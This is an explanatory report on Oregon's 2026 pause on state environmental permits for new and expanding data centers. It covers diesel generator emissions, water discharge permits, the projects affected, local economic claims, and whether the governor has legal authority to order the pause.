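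| Tier 2 with a 90% cut | 0.64 | 0.07 | about 1,420 |

The Tier 2 row is the most useful for Oregon's existing fleet, but it is approximate. Emissions vary with engine load, and companies often install more generators than they need, so a campus would rarely run all 40 at full power. Under EPA's assumption of 500 hours, the same campus would have the potential to emit about 350 tons a year, so it would need limits to avoid becoming a major source.

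Those limits are weaker in an emergency. Federal rules do not limit how many hours emergency generators can run during an outage, as Oregon DEQ's *Emergency and Non-Emergency Engines* confirms. DEQ's only rule for emergency running at sites below the major source threshold is that each data center must keep its total emissions, including those from emergencies, under 100 tons a year.

Even that total might not hold in a long blackout. Oregon's permits limit each campus to around 700,000 gallons of diesel a year. DEQ's air quality administrator, Ali Mirzakhalili, told OPB that Amazon would probably exceed this limit in an extended outage, and said, "We're not going to stop that." Trying to stop it would put the agency in a difficult position, since some of the servers may support essential services.

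No federal or state rule requires pollution controls on emergency generators, on the grounds that they rarely run. California, Illinois, Virginia and Washington have strictly limited data centers' use of generators without controls. Oregon's streamlined permit requires controls, but a company can choose the ordinary permit instead. The template for the streamlined permit requires operators to keep the controls on whenever they run a generator for non-emergency reasons. It is less explicit about outages, although an operator would have little reason to turn the controls off.

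The permit is therefore strictest about testing, although state regulators told OPB that testing does not release a worrying amount of pollution. They are worried about a regional outage, which the permit does much less to address. When DEQ set the 30,000-horsepower threshold, its staff wrote in the memo that short-term emissions during an outage were the real concern, and that a permit would at least let the agency make sure companies maintained their engines properly.

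The federal government can also widen what counts as an emergency. In 2026 the US Department of Energy issued orders that let data centers in other parts of the country run their generators to relieve the grid. EPA treats running under such an order as emergency use, with no limit on hours. Most Oregon data centers are not normally allowed to run their generators at a utility's request.

### OPB's estimate for a regional blackout

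Oregon has not modeled what would happen if many data centers lost power together. OPB estimated that an hour-long blackout across the Lower Umatilla Basin could cause as much diesel pollution as 38,000 semi-trucks driving for an hour. That is about twice what all the vehicles on Oregon's roads emit in the same time.

Ehrlich described the method in *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026). The estimate covers Amazon's 14 data centers along a 30-mile stretch of the Columbia River. Ehrlich used DEQ permits to build a database of every generator there, then removed the Tier 4 generators at four sites because those generators emit much less. The Uptime Institute, a consultancy for data center operators, and the Better Data Center Project, which campaigns for cleaner data centers, worked out scenarios for how many generators would run and how hard. Ehrlich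 averaged their projections and published the low-end result, about 9 tons of nitrogen oxides an hour.

OPB's figure of 9 tons an hour is plausible. At the Tier 2 rate, generators would emit that much while producing about 1,280 megawatts, roughly a third of the total backup capacity at the 14 sites. If every generator ran at full power without emission controls, the total would be about 26 tons an hour. OPB therefore allowed for much of the capacity being idle.

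The comparison with trucks is based on nitrogen oxides, so it does not show how much soot the generators would produce. It also covers only what would leave the exhaust stacks. The amount people breathed would depend on the wind, the height of the stacks and how far away they lived. Estimating that exposure would take regional modeling like the work Washington's regulators are already doing.

Amazon disputed Ehrlich's early calculations, saying its own numbers were significantly lower, but did not explain the difference. Ehrlich later found and corrected an error, and Amazon did not challenge the math in the final version. It objected mainly to the scenario. Spokesperson Adrienne Talbot said the whole territory of the Umatilla Electric Cooperative, the local utility, would have to lose power at once, which had never happened in the utility's 89 years.

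Amazon's record of local outages is good evidence that such a blackout is unlikely in any given year. But two weeks after Talbot's statement, a wildfire cut power to the entire territory of a neighboring utility, the Oregon Trail Electric Cooperative, for about an hour. The risk may also be rising with the region's demand for electricity. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council, which oversees the reliability of the western grid, projects that the Pacific Northwest could face more than 700 hours of potential power failures a year by 2034.

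OPB could not make the same estimate for The Dalles. Google asked DEQ to keep the list of its generators there confidential as a trade secret, and the agency agreed, although Amazon had let DEQ publish the same information about its own generators.

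## Water permits: discharge to land, to rivers and through city sewers

Almost every large data center needs an air permit for its generators. It may also need a water permit from DEQ, depending on how it cools its servers and where the used water goes. A company needs a DEQ permit to spread the water on land or discharge it to a river or canal, but a city permit to send it into the city's sewers.

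### What is in the wastewater

Data centers mostly discharge cooling water. Oregon DEQ calls it "non-contact" because it carries heat away from machinery without touching raw materials or products. It usually starts out as drinking water or groundwater, according to DEQ's *NPDES Permit Renewal 100-J General Permit*. Some systems use the water once and discharge it. Others recirculate it through a cooling tower, where part of it evaporates and removes heat.

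Minerals don't evaporate, so they build up in the water that remains. Operators drain some of that water, called blowdown, and replace it with fresh water before the minerals damage the equipment. Suppose a data center takes in 120,000 gallons a day and evaporates 90,000. It discharges the remaining 30,000 gallons, which contain all the minerals from the original 120,000, at four times the concentration.

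Blowdown is also warm, and it can contain chlorine and other chemicals that operators add to prevent corrosion and kill bacteria. In *Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers*, a set of DEQ slides for the advisory committee, Kucinski (2026) listed the source water and the additives as the main challenges in permitting this wastewater. A site that cools its servers with air, or keeps its water in a sealed loop, may have little or nothing to discharge.

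### DEQ's four options

The Clean Water Act generally prohibits discharging pollutants into surface water through a pipe, ditch or similar channel without an NPDES permit. The EPA has authorized DEQ to run that program in Oregon, according to *Navigating Oregon's New 1200-Z Industrial Stormwater Discharge General Permit*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. WPCF permits cover discharge to land. DEQ's main concern with them is groundwater, which supplies most Oregonians with water.

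Both permits come in a general and an individual form. DEQ writes a general permit once, with standard terms for many similar facilities, and each company then registers for coverage. It writes an individual permit for one facility and its particular discharge. Kucinski gave data centers four options, depending on where the water goes and how much there is:

| Destination | Smaller discharges | Larger discharges |
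|---|---|---|
| Land | WPCF general permit 2501, up to 25,000 gallons a day | WPCF individual permit |
| River or other surface water | NPDES general permit 100-J, up to 500,000 gallons a day | NPDES individual permit |

The site that discharges 30,000 gallons a day is just over the limit for land but far below the limit for surface water. A site that took in 5 million gallons a day, the maximum in the senators' July letter, would discharge 1.25 million if it concentrated its water to the same degree. It would need an individual permit to discharge to either land or surface water.

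State rules require a company to apply at least 180 days before it needs an NPDES permit and at least 60 days before it needs a WPCF permit (Wigal, 2025, *1200-Z renewal application submittal deadline extension*). To start discharging on 1 July 2027, when the pause ends, a company would therefore have to apply by 2 January to discharge to a river, or by 2 May to discharge to land. DEQ may take longer than these periods to decide.

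### Discharge to land and the nitrate problem

The example site would need an individual WPCF permit from DEQ to discharge its 30,000 gallons a day to land. It could get below the limit for general permit 2501 by recycling its water more. If it still evaporated 90,000 gallons a day but let the minerals reach five times their original concentration, it would discharge only 22,500 gallons a day and could apply for coverage under that permit. However, the discharged water would be saltier and would carry nearly as much salt in total.

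The same calculation applies to nitrate, a serious problem in the Lower Umatilla Basin, where Amazon has most of its Oregon data centers. The state declared parts of the basin a groundwater management area in 1990, but nitrate levels have only risen since, according to *Lawsuit accuses PGE, Tillamook Creamery of fueling nitrate pollution in Eastern Oregon* (Sierra, 2025). Consuming large amounts of nitrate can cause illness, and babies and pregnant people are especially vulnerable. Many residents outside the cities drink from private wells, which don't have to meet the standards for city water.

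Studies have found that irrigated agriculture is the largest source of the nitrate. Farmers in the basin use fertilizer and wastewater on their fields, and nitrate the crops don't absorb can seep into the groundwater. The Port of Morrow, in Boardman, supplies some of that wastewater, which comes from local industry. In December 2025 four residents sued the electric utility Portland General Electric and another company over the nitrate in wastewater the two companies had sent to the port.

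A cooling tower concentrates any nitrate already in the water but doesn't create it. If a data center drew water with 5 milligrams of nitrate (measured as nitrogen) per liter, half the federal limit for drinking water, and concentrated it fourfold, the discharge would contain 20 milligrams per liter, twice the limit. Crops can use that nitrogen if farmers apply the right amount during the growing season. In winter, much of it could end up in the groundwater.

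*Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium*, from the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, claims that data centers have "supercharged" the contamination in Morrow County. They could plausibly have made it worse, but the group itself attributes the underlying crisis to chemical fertilizers and industrial wastewater. "Supercharged" is too strong without measurements of how much nitrate data centers add.

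### Rivers and irrigation canals

At 30,000 gallons a day, the site is small enough for general permit 100-J, which covers cooling water and blowdown. Oregon DEQ's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Waste Discharge Permit* (2024) sets the conditions. The water can be no warmer than 32°C (about 90°F), and the usual limit in salmon and steelhead spawning areas is 13.3°C (56°F) during the spawning period. The permit also bans treatment chemicals that contain chromium, copper or zinc.

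Chlorine may be a bigger obstacle. The permit allows no more than 0.019 milligrams per liter on any day. Federal rules allow tap water to contain up to 4 milligrams per liter, about 200 times as much. A data center that cools its servers with city water might therefore have to remove the chlorine before discharging the water.

The general permit is also unavailable for new discharges to many waters that are already too warm or polluted. The Columbia is one of them, so a new site in Boardman or The Dalles would need an individual NPDES permit from DEQ to discharge to the river, even for 30,000 gallons a day. DEQ limits how many companies can register for the general permit on the main stem of the Willamette, and allows only three on the stretch that includes Salem.

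Many data centers in eastern Oregon are next to irrigation canals. DEQ treats the canals as surface water, so a company needs an NPDES permit to discharge to them. When DEQ was revising 100-J in 2023, the Hermiston Irrigation District and three other commenters asked it to raise the limit to 1.5 million gallons a day, enough to irrigate one 125-acre field. They also proposed a higher limit specifically for data centers, or an exemption. They argued that farmers could reuse the water and that fish don't live in the canals.

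DEQ refused, explaining in its *100-J NPDES General Permit Response to Comments* that it also had to protect the waters downstream. Two commenters had said the discharges would not affect those waters, but DEQ replied that it lacked evidence to support that conclusion. It did agree to relax the heat limits for canals without a designated fish use if the company can show its water will not make streams further down too warm.

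A company registered under 100-J can also use its cooling water to irrigate its own land or a neighbor's, but only during the growing season and under a DEQ-approved plan. The permit sets numerical benchmarks for salt, sodium and acidity in this water. It sets none for nitrate, but requires companies to avoid overloading the soil with nutrients or letting contaminants leach into groundwater. The example site might therefore be able to irrigate fields with its water in summer without a WPCF permit, but it would still need somewhere to send the water in winter.

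### City sewers and the letter's second instruction

If the example site sends its 30,000 gallons a day to a city sewer, it needs the city's permission but not a discharge permit from DEQ. Portland, The Dalles, Hillsboro, Hermiston, Boardman and Umatilla have data centers connected to their sewers, according to Kucinski. These cities regulate them through pretreatment programs, which set conditions on what industrial customers can put into the sewers.

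City officials have to consider how much water a data center will send, how hot it will be, and whether it needs extra treatment. Too much heat can disrupt the bacteria that sewage plants rely on to break down waste. Ordinary treatment doesn't remove dissolved salts, so they pass through the plant into the river or onto the land where the city discharges its water.

The city needs good information from the company to make these decisions, but may have trouble getting it. In 2017 an Amazon representative would not give Hermiston's city manager wastewater data unless the city signed a nondisclosure agreement, according to an email that Oregon Rural Action obtained through a records request. OPB reported that the group had found such agreements between Amazon and nine local governments in the area, and that Amazon did not respond to a request for comment before publication.

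DEQ can hold a city responsible for its sewer system even when someone else does the building. In January 2026, it warned the City of Umatilla that construction of the Ballard Phase 3 development had begun before DEQ had reviewed the plans. Under state rules, DEQ normally must approve plans for sewers and treatment works before construction. Oregon DEQ's *Warning Letter with Opportunity to Correct* (2026) treated the city as the violator because it held the permit for the plant that would receive the development's wastewater. The warning does not identify the development as a data center, but the same rule would apply to one.

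Kotek's second instruction, on city and county wastewater permits, prevents cities from expanding their service to data centers but shouldn't cut off existing customers. When an NPDES permit expires before DEQ has renewed it, DEQ can continue the old one. The holder can then keep operating but can't make significant changes, according to Oregon DEQ's 2021 presentation to legislators, *DEQ Permit Program Informational Item Presentation*. A city waiting for a renewal could therefore keep treating the wastewater it already receives, but it might not be able to enlarge its plant or take a very different kind of wastewater.

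If a city could take another 30,000 gallons a day without exceeding the limits in its current permit, it could accept the new data center without asking DEQ to change anything. The company would probably still be stuck, because it would need an air permit for its generators.

The pause on water permits matters most when a company already has its air permit. For example, a company might have DEQ's approval for all the generators at a planned campus but be unable to open the last building until the city expands its treatment plant. Cities can also lose money they were counting on for such work. Umatilla's estimate of the pause's cost included $12 million in water infrastructure improvements.

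### Stormwater and new coverage under general permits

Builders usually need a water permit before they start work, because rain can wash soil and other pollutants off a construction site. Oregon DEQ's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Construction Stormwater Discharge Permit* (1200-C) is the general permit for this runoff and is valid until December 2030. Under federal rules, a project generally needs such a permit if it will disturb an acre or more and the runoff could reach surface water. A hyperscale data center would easily exceed the one-acre threshold.

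It is unclear whether the pause covers these permits. Read literally, the "all" in the first reports includes 1200-C, which is an NPDES permit, but neither those reports nor the later statement from Kotek's office mentions stormwater. By contrast, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) specifically includes stormwater among the approvals that New York may suspend under its pause on data centers, which began in July 2026.

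It is also unclear from public statements whether the pause applies to new coverage under 100-J. DEQ stops work on a permit at the public comment stage, but it took comments on 100-J in 2023, before issuing it, so a company that registers now doesn't need a new draft. DEQ could keep registering data centers on the grounds that it is only applying an existing permit. That would be hard to reconcile with Kotek's instruction, because registration allows the company to discharge. DEQ seems more likely to hold these applications back.

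Existing users of 100-J should be safer, partly because the pause applies only to new or expanding data centers. The previous version of the permit expired in 2001, and DEQ did not replace it until April 2024. Most facilities that have been discharging under the old terms must apply for the new permit by 31 May 2027, according to Oregon DEQ's *100-J General NPDES Permit*. That is a month before the pause ends, but their old coverage continues until DEQ decides on their applications.

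For a company with an empty site, the stormwater question is more urgent. If DEQ is still granting 1200-C coverage, the company may be able to clear and level the land this winter, though it would still need an air permit before installing its generators. If the pause includes 1200-C, even the earthwork may have to wait until July.

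## Which projects are caught and which are not

The permit pause applies to new or expanding data centers, but published accounts of Kotek's letter don't define "new" or "expanding" or mention a minimum size. In most cases, DEQ's ordinary permit rules determine whether a project is affected, because the pause can stop only projects that still need a DEQ permit.

New York's pause is much more specific. It covers data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* adds that the pause exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and that it holds back most applications that were still incomplete on 14 July 2026. Kotek's office has announced no such exemptions. If an Oregon university applied for an air permit for a computing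 center, DEQ would probably have to hold the permit back, whereas New York would let a similar application proceed.

"Expanding" is the harder word to apply. Adding a building with its own generators clearly counts. A company that replaces old servers with more powerful ones in the same hall will use more electricity, but it may need nothing from DEQ unless it also adds generators or discharges more water. If it needs nothing, the pause would not stop the upgrade.

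It also lets existing data centers keep operating. Those east of the Cascades occupy 15.7 million square feet, a project manager from the research firm ECOnorthwest told legislators in September, according to Sierra.

### Amazon's proposed site near Boardman

The clearest example of a project the pause has probably stopped is Amazon's proposed hyperscale data center near Boardman, in Morrow County. DEQ opened a public comment period on the draft air permit in early September. Dozens of residents wrote to ask for an in-person hearing, and 700 people signed a petition for one, according to figures from Oregon Rural Action in The Corvallis Advocate. DEQ's rules generally require a hearing on this kind of permit if ten people request it in writing, so the residents had a good chance of getting one.

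The application was still under review in mid-October, and no decision or hearing has been reported since. Oregon Rural Action said only that the pause could affect the project. DEQ has very likely stopped work on it, because the agency says it stops at the public comment stage, and this draft had reached that stage about a month before Kotek sent her letter.

Amazon therefore stands to lose nearly the full 265 days at Boardman. It should be among the first in line in July, since DEQ has already collected many of the comments. If the agency still had to hold a hearing, it would need to announce the hearing first, which could delay a decision until August or later.

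In September the chair of the Morrow County commissioners, David Sykes, told Sierra that decisions about data centers on private property belonged to local government. The county's planner, Tamra Mabbott, didn't think any of the planned data centers involved state land. They were probably right that the state land pause would make little difference there, but the permit pause applies regardless of who owns the land.

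### The four projects in Umatilla

The City of Umatilla has four data center projects, according to Megaw's *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief* (2026). One is about two-thirds of the way through permitting, another is halfway, and the other two are under contract.

The pause covers all four projects if they still need DEQ permits, but it may not have delayed any of them yet, because DEQ keeps working on applications until they reach public comment. It's hard to estimate when the pause will start to delay the two projects already in permitting, because it's unclear how much of the remaining work is DEQ's and how much belongs to the city or other agencies.

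The two projects under contract have presumably not reached the draft stage, so the pause itself may not affect them. But their developers could back out before then. A company that has agreed to a deal but spent little money can withdraw fairly cheaply, and it now has to consider a permit freeze and a new, still-unwritten state law.

Kotek's second instruction could also delay these projects if the city needed to change its own wastewater permit to serve them.

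### Hillsboro's tax approvals

Many projects in Hillsboro have approval for tax breaks but not necessarily permits. *Hillsboro data center fight heads to court* (Bartholomew, 2026) reported that the city recently approved 17 applications for enterprise zone tax breaks. The applicants include Adobe, CoreWeave, Dropbox and QTS, and most already have data centers in the city. All applied before 5 June, when House Bill 4084 closed the program to new data centers.

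A tax break does not authorize a company to install generators, so these approvals don't exempt projects from the permit pause. The applications appear to cover updates to existing data centers and possibly new ones at three sites, two on farmland and one at a closed corporate park. The pause presumably covers any of the three new sites that needs an air permit and doesn't have one. Whether it affects the updates depends on whether the company needs more generators. A project that already has all its DEQ permits can go ahead.

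On 22 June the land-use nonprofit 1000 Friends of Oregon sued Hillsboro and Washington County to nullify the tax approvals. The other plaintiffs include a sitting city councilor, Kipperlyn Sinclair, and the state's largest teachers' union. The plaintiffs allege that Hillsboro rushed the approvals through before the June deadline without public notice or proper council oversight. City staff have said that they can't refuse an application that meets the requirements in state law and council policy. If the plaintiffs win, the companies could lose their tax breaks and be unable to reapply until the bar in House Bill 4084 expires.

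Hillsboro officials had earlier defended data centers as a source of economic activity and jobs, but after Kotek's letter, OPB reported that they had embraced the push to slow and regulate development. The city already had a temporary moratorium on land-use applications, so some developers there face a local barrier as well as the state one.

North Plains, a small city just northwest of Hillsboro, is seeking to go further. Its council voted unanimously to have staff start work on a permanent ban, which would still require public hearings and changes to the land-use code. The city once considered setting aside 100 acres for data centers to raise tax revenue, but dropped the idea after residents strongly opposed the urban growth boundary expansion that came with it.

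### The Salem project after the land sale

Kotek ended the state's contract in the Salem project, according to the Oregon Governor's Office, but that did not stop the developers from going ahead on private land.

The permit pause probably affects the $5 billion Salem data center, at least until July 2027. A project that size would almost certainly need enough backup generators to require an air permit, and there has been no report that the developers have one. This is an inference from the project's size, since neither DEQ nor Kotek's office has said the pause affects it.

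By mid-October, according to Kotek's office, no state agency was considering a data center on state land or property. The state land pause therefore had no pending request to block, and nearly all the practical effect came from the permit pause.

### Sites that already have permits

A company that got its air permit before the letter should be able to build what the permit allows, even if it has not started construction. Kotek told DEQ to stop issuing permits, and no account of the letter suggests that she told the agency to revoke any. The pause could still hold up the project if the company needs a water permit or wants more generators than it first planned.

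New York generally exempted companies whose applications were complete by the cutoff date. Oregon requires projects to be further along in the process. Under its practice, DEQ would still hold back Amazon's draft permit for Boardman, which was already out for comment.

An operating data center that renews its permit without changes is neither new nor expanding, so the pause should not apply. Nobody has reported how DEQ handles these renewals, but wrongly pausing or processing one would do little immediate harm, because the old permit stays in force during DEQ's review if the company applied on time.

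Many companies already depend on this. As of October 2025, 54% of DEQ's NPDES permits had passed their expiration dates and were continuing under the old terms, according to the agency's *2025 Annual Report*. In an undated reply, DEQ told legislators that 71% of its Air Contaminant Discharge Permits and 45% of its Title V air permits were current, against a target of 80% for each. These figures cover all industries.

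It is less clear whether the pause covers replacement generators. OPB (2026) noted that Amazon could replace its older units with ones that have pollution controls, which would reduce the pollution from a long blackout. If the company kept the same number and size of generators, it would be hard to call the change an expansion. But DEQ may need to approve the new equipment or modify the permit, and it could delay that approval if it reads "all" data center permits literally. DEQ would have good reason to approve such a project, because a delay would keep dirtier engines in service. If Amazon also added capacity, the pause would apply.

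### Small data centers and Lane County

The air permit rules give the pause an unofficial size threshold. A site whose emergency engines total less than 30,000 horsepower (roughly 20 megawatts of electricity) generally needs no air permit for them. If the site also cools its servers with air, or sends a modest amount of water to a city sewer that has room for it, the developer may need none of the four permits Kotek paused, and the project could go ahead.

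Oregon's threshold is much lower than New York's 50 megawatts, but New York counts the electricity a data center can use, while Oregon counts the power of its backup engines. A 30-megawatt data center with full diesel backup would be too small for New York's pause but large enough for Oregon's.

The pause can also apply to a site that starts below the threshold and later expands. A site with six generators of 2.5 megawatts each has 15 megawatts of backup and needs no air permit for them. If the owner added four more, the total would be 25 megawatts, and the site would need a permit that DEQ cannot currently issue.

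Lane County is the only place where a large data center could avoid the pause on air permits, because the Lane Regional Air Protection Agency issues them there. The agency already regulates emergency generators at other kinds of sites. Its *Standard Air Contaminant Discharge Permit (ACDP)* (2024) for the University of Oregon lists 15 emergency generators with a combined capacity of about 9 megawatts.

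A developer might not save much time by moving to the regional agency's area. The agency took more than two years to issue the university's permit, from the application in November 2021 to approval in February 2024. The campus was already operating, so the agency may have had less reason to hurry than it would with a new building. The agency also regulates only air, so a data center that needed an NPDES or WPCF permit would still have to get it from DEQ, and the pause would apply.

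### Umatilla's emergency and its estimates

The Umatilla City Council declared an emergency on 20 October, citing "the threat of widespread financial loss". Councilors sought a reversal and hoped to rally other communities with data centers. In a report to the council, City Manager David Stockdale argued that the city should not have to wait for companies to abandon their investments before acting. Few people attended the meeting. Two of the three residents who testified had concerns about data centers, and one of them, Mary Cahill, wondered whether the town had become too dependent on the industry's money.

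Megaw explains that Umatilla made the declaration because it was worried about future projects and services, not because of an immediate budget shortfall. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban* that the city manager had ruled out bankruptcy.

City officials estimated that the pause would cost Umatilla $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure that developers would have paid for. They also warned of lost revenue for the county and the local school, fire and hospital districts. The city expects the effects to last at least two years, well beyond the pause.

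The size of the loss depends mainly on whether developers leave or wait. If every project started 265 days late, the city would receive about $1.8 million less in tax payments. A two-year delay would cost it $5 million. The city would lose $2.5 million every year only if the developers gave up. The $12 million is an upper limit on the harm, because some of the water works would presumably serve the new data centers, and the city would need them less if nobody built there.

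The threat to homeowners' tax relief looks smaller. In November 2025 Umatilla voters approved a $19.8 million bond for a police station, which the city says it needed in order to tax companies that have enterprise zone breaks. The city says Amazon, the data center company Sabey and other large businesses would pay 93.5% of the cost, so most of the money would come from companies that are already there. The city now expects new developers to help fund tax relief for homeowners. But the bond was due to add an average of only $0.27 for every $1,000 of assessed value, or about $68 a year on a home assessed at $250,000. If the relief only offsets that tax, such a household could lose at most $68 a year.

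The investment figures are much larger and harder to check. In the November petition, the city and Umatilla County say the pause threatens to drive away more than $1.2 billion in additional private investment still under negotiation. Udinmwen's headline gives a figure of $5 billion for the private funding at risk. The higher figure may include projects already in permitting, since the city and county call theirs "additional", but neither source breaks its total down by project.

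The petition's number deserves more weight because the city and county may have to defend it in court. But it is a poor guide to how much money would reach Umatilla's residents, because it measures what companies might spend, and much of a data center's cost is servers and electrical equipment made elsewhere.

### Amazon's warning about jobs

Shannon Kellogg, the Amazon Web Services vice president who complained about the lack of consultation, said the pause would "eliminate thousands of construction jobs, hundreds of onsite operational jobs" and halt billions of dollars in planned investment. The statement gave no exact numbers and did not tie the losses to particular sites.

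ECOnorthwest used an economic model to estimate that Oregon's existing data centers directly employ 2,630 people, McNamara reported. The firm calls its estimates preliminary. That is an average of about 67 jobs at each of the 39 campuses in DEQ's count, so by this rough measure, "hundreds" of permanent jobs would be the staff of several average campuses. The claim is plausible if Amazon plans to expand at a number of sites, but it's probably too high for the Boardman project alone.

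In the same model, existing operations support 10,400 jobs in total. That total includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where data center workers and suppliers' employees spend their pay. The pause does not stop existing operations, so 10,400 is not an estimate of the jobs at risk.

Kellogg's claim about construction is harder to judge. ECOnorthwest found that building data centers had directly created about 3,900 jobs and $980 million in labor income. About $250,000 per job is high for one year of construction work, so the income probably covers several years. If Amazon is right that thousands of jobs depend on its plans, the pause threatens a large share of the construction work the industry has supported in Oregon.

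Construction workers would also have less protection from a temporary delay than the company or the city. According to the advisory committee's preliminary report, companies often expand a campus over many years, which gives crews steady work. A nine-month gap could force some workers to leave the area, even if Amazon started again in July. Some work will continue at first because projects that already have their permits can proceed. The pause would delay the remaining work rather than eliminate it, unless Amazon cancels its projects or moves them to another state. Amazon has a good reason to resume building, since it has already invested heavily in land, buildings and power lines around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla.

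### Oregon Rural Action's case for the pause

Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action sees the pause as a chance to change the rules before companies build more. Lay told OPB that the state needs new laws "to protect all of Oregon from these massive corporations". The group's concerns include how much water and electricity data centers use and how little the public can find out about them.

The strongest part of this case is timing. If DEQ issued permits this winter, companies could install generators and cooling systems that stay in use for decades, and legislators might struggle to impose new standards on them afterward. A delay of less than a year is easier to undo. This argument is strongest for large new sites like Boardman and weaker for modest changes to an existing campus.

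Amazon has tried to ease concerns about water. At a legislative hearing in September, Courtney Lee, who manages state and local policy for Amazon Web Services, said that an Amazon data center uses less water than the local agriculture industry. The comparison is not very informative because it sets one data center against an entire industry, and the region has more than 50 data centers.

Support for tighter rules extends beyond environmental groups and western Oregon cities. Jim Doherty, a Republican rancher and former Morrow County commissioner, traveled to Salem for the September rally. He worries that data centers will worsen the region's nitrate problem, and he gives Amazon little credit for its community spending because it receives tax breaks.

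In November Oregon Rural Action found that nine local governments had signed non-disclosure agreements with Amazon. Two of them, the City of Umatilla and Umatilla County, are asking a court to lift the pause. According to the group, the agreements renew automatically every three years, and their terms apply for five years after either side ends them.

The confidentiality agreements may make Umatilla's estimates harder for residents to check, especially for the investment still under negotiation. They also weaken the city's case that the public should trust its account of the benefits, because residents may not be able to see the information needed to weigh those benefits against the effects on water. The agreements do not show that the estimates are wrong, since companies commonly ask for confidentiality while they negotiate over land and taxes.

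OPB reported that Amazon has committed to stop using non-disclosure agreements, but that would not necessarily free officials who have already signed one. Under the terms Oregon Rural Action described, an agreement that ended in December 2026 would still bind them until December 2031 unless Amazon released them sooner.

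## Whether the governor may order the pause

The City of Umatilla and Umatilla County argue that Kotek had no power to stop DEQ from deciding data center permits. Their argument is good because Oregon law puts a commission between the governor and the agency, and the general permit statutes do not authorize suspending permits for a whole industry. The state's better replies are about timing and procedure.

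### Who controls DEQ

The five-member Environmental Quality Commission oversees DEQ. Under the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 468* (2023), the governor appoints the members to four-year terms, with the Senate's approval. The commission sets DEQ's policies, adopts its rules and appoints its director, who serves "at the pleasure of the commission". The director runs the agency and enforces environmental law, subject to the commission's policy direction.

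None of these provisions lets the governor give the director orders or dismiss the director. The governor does appoint the heads of some other agencies, such as the Department of Energy, according to the State of Oregon's *Agency Head & Board/Commission Appointment Requirements* (2023).

Kotek still has a lot of influence over DEQ. She can remove commission members, and the statute doesn't list any reasons she must give. *Legislative Review of Executive Appointments* (Porter, 2026) lists five members whose terms all began after Kotek took office in January 2023, although one still needed Senate confirmation. If DEQ director Feldon had refused to follow the letter, Kotek herself could not have fired Feldon, but she could have pressed the commission to do it and replaced members who declined.

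That influence may help explain why DEQ complied, but it doesn't make the instruction lawful. To defend the instruction, the state could cite Oregon's constitution, which gives the governor the chief executive power and a duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Its lawyers could argue that this includes supervising how an executive agency schedules its work. But the governor has to execute the laws the legislature passed, and the legislature gave policy direction over DEQ to the commission, which weakens the argument.

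The commission could have given the pause a stronger legal basis by adopting it as a rule, but coverage of the pause mentions no commission vote. Oregon agencies can adopt a temporary rule without the usual notice if they find that waiting would cause serious harm. A temporary rule lasts at most 180 days, so one adopted on the day of the letter would expire on 7 April 2027. For the rule to last until 1 July, the commission would have to adopt it on or after 2 January.

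Kotek has used a more formal power over a DEQ permit before. In the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Declares State of Emergency Due to Risk of Economic Shutdown*, she made an exception to the Port of Morrow's wastewater permit that let the port spread wastewater on certain fields in the Lower Umatilla Basin if necessary. Oregon's emergency law allows a governor to suspend agency rules that would hinder the response to an emergency. Kotek did not declare an emergency over data centers, so she can't rely on that law for the permit pause.

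### What DEQ must do with an application

Chapter 468 requires a company to apply on DEQ's form and lets the agency ask for plans and other information to decide whether the company is eligible. If DEQ issues the permit, it must specify how long the permit lasts and what conditions apply.

The chapter also lists grounds on which DEQ can refuse a permit: a false statement in the application, a breach of permit conditions, or a violation of environmental law or of the commission's rules and orders. The list does not include the unpopularity of the applicant's industry or the possibility that the legislature may soon change the law. The director must approve a refusal, and the company can challenge it in a contested case, a hearing before the agency with evidence and witnesses.

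These provisions don't set a deadline for DEQ's decision, and the 180-day and 60-day periods for water permits bind only the applicant. The legislature did give DEQ 60 days to act when a company gives notice of a smaller change to an air pollution source. The state could argue that legislators knew how to set a deadline and chose to leave the timing of ordinary permits to the agency.

Another part of Chapter 468 helps the state a little. DEQ can charge applicants for faster service, but it may not change its "processing priorities or schedules" because it expects such a payment. The legislature evidently assumed that DEQ would have priorities and schedules, and it ruled out only one reason for changing them. But this is weak support for a power to stop deciding one industry's applications for nine months.

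### The petition and the state's possible replies

According to OPB, the petition is based on DEQ's rules for deciding on permits, none of which Kotek amended, suspended or repealed. The city and county therefore argue that DEQ must keep considering applications on their merits, and that the pause is a "categorical suspension" beyond the governor's authority. They want a judge to order DEQ to resume processing data center applications.

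The state has made only one of the replies discussed here. In October, before the petition, Kotek's office told OPB that the pause fell within DEQ's "administrative authority". DEQ declined to comment on the petition. The other replies are arguments the state's lawyers could make.

Public.Law's *ORS 183.700*, a section of the Oregon Revised Statutes, supports the petition's premise that DEQ must judge each application under its rules. The section covers DEQ's air and wastewater permits and describes them as requiring decisions "on a case-by-case basis for each applicant". The state could reply that the section is about explaining permit criteria to applicants and does not tell DEQ when to decide, and that DEQ will still consider every application individually after 1 July. That is a fair answer on timing, but it doesn't identify a law that allows DEQ to pause permits.

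It is hard to dispute that Kotek changed no rule. The state's best reply is that she didn't have to, because the letter sets the timing of DEQ's work without changing the pollution standards. Oregon law exempts some internal instructions from the procedure for adopting rules, but only if they do not substantially affect the interests of the public. A nine-month halt to permits for an industry that invests billions of dollars probably does affect those interests substantially.

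The two sides disagree most about the third step, that the pause has no legal basis. In its reply, Kotek's office attributes the authority to DEQ, not the governor. On this view, Kotek asked the agency to use a power it already had. This is a sensible defense of the letter because it avoids claiming that the governor can command the director. But the office did not name a statute. It justified the pause by saying that Oregonians expect "thoughtful, responsible decisions" about data centers, which is a reason for new legislation, not a ground for refusing a permit.

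The state could also argue that a delay is not a denial, since DEQ has refused nobody and every company keeps its application. That distinction holds for a company whose draft DEQ is still working on. For a company whose draft is ready, the delay could be worse than a refusal in one respect, because it leaves the company with no decision to challenge. A refusal would let the company demand a hearing and then appeal.

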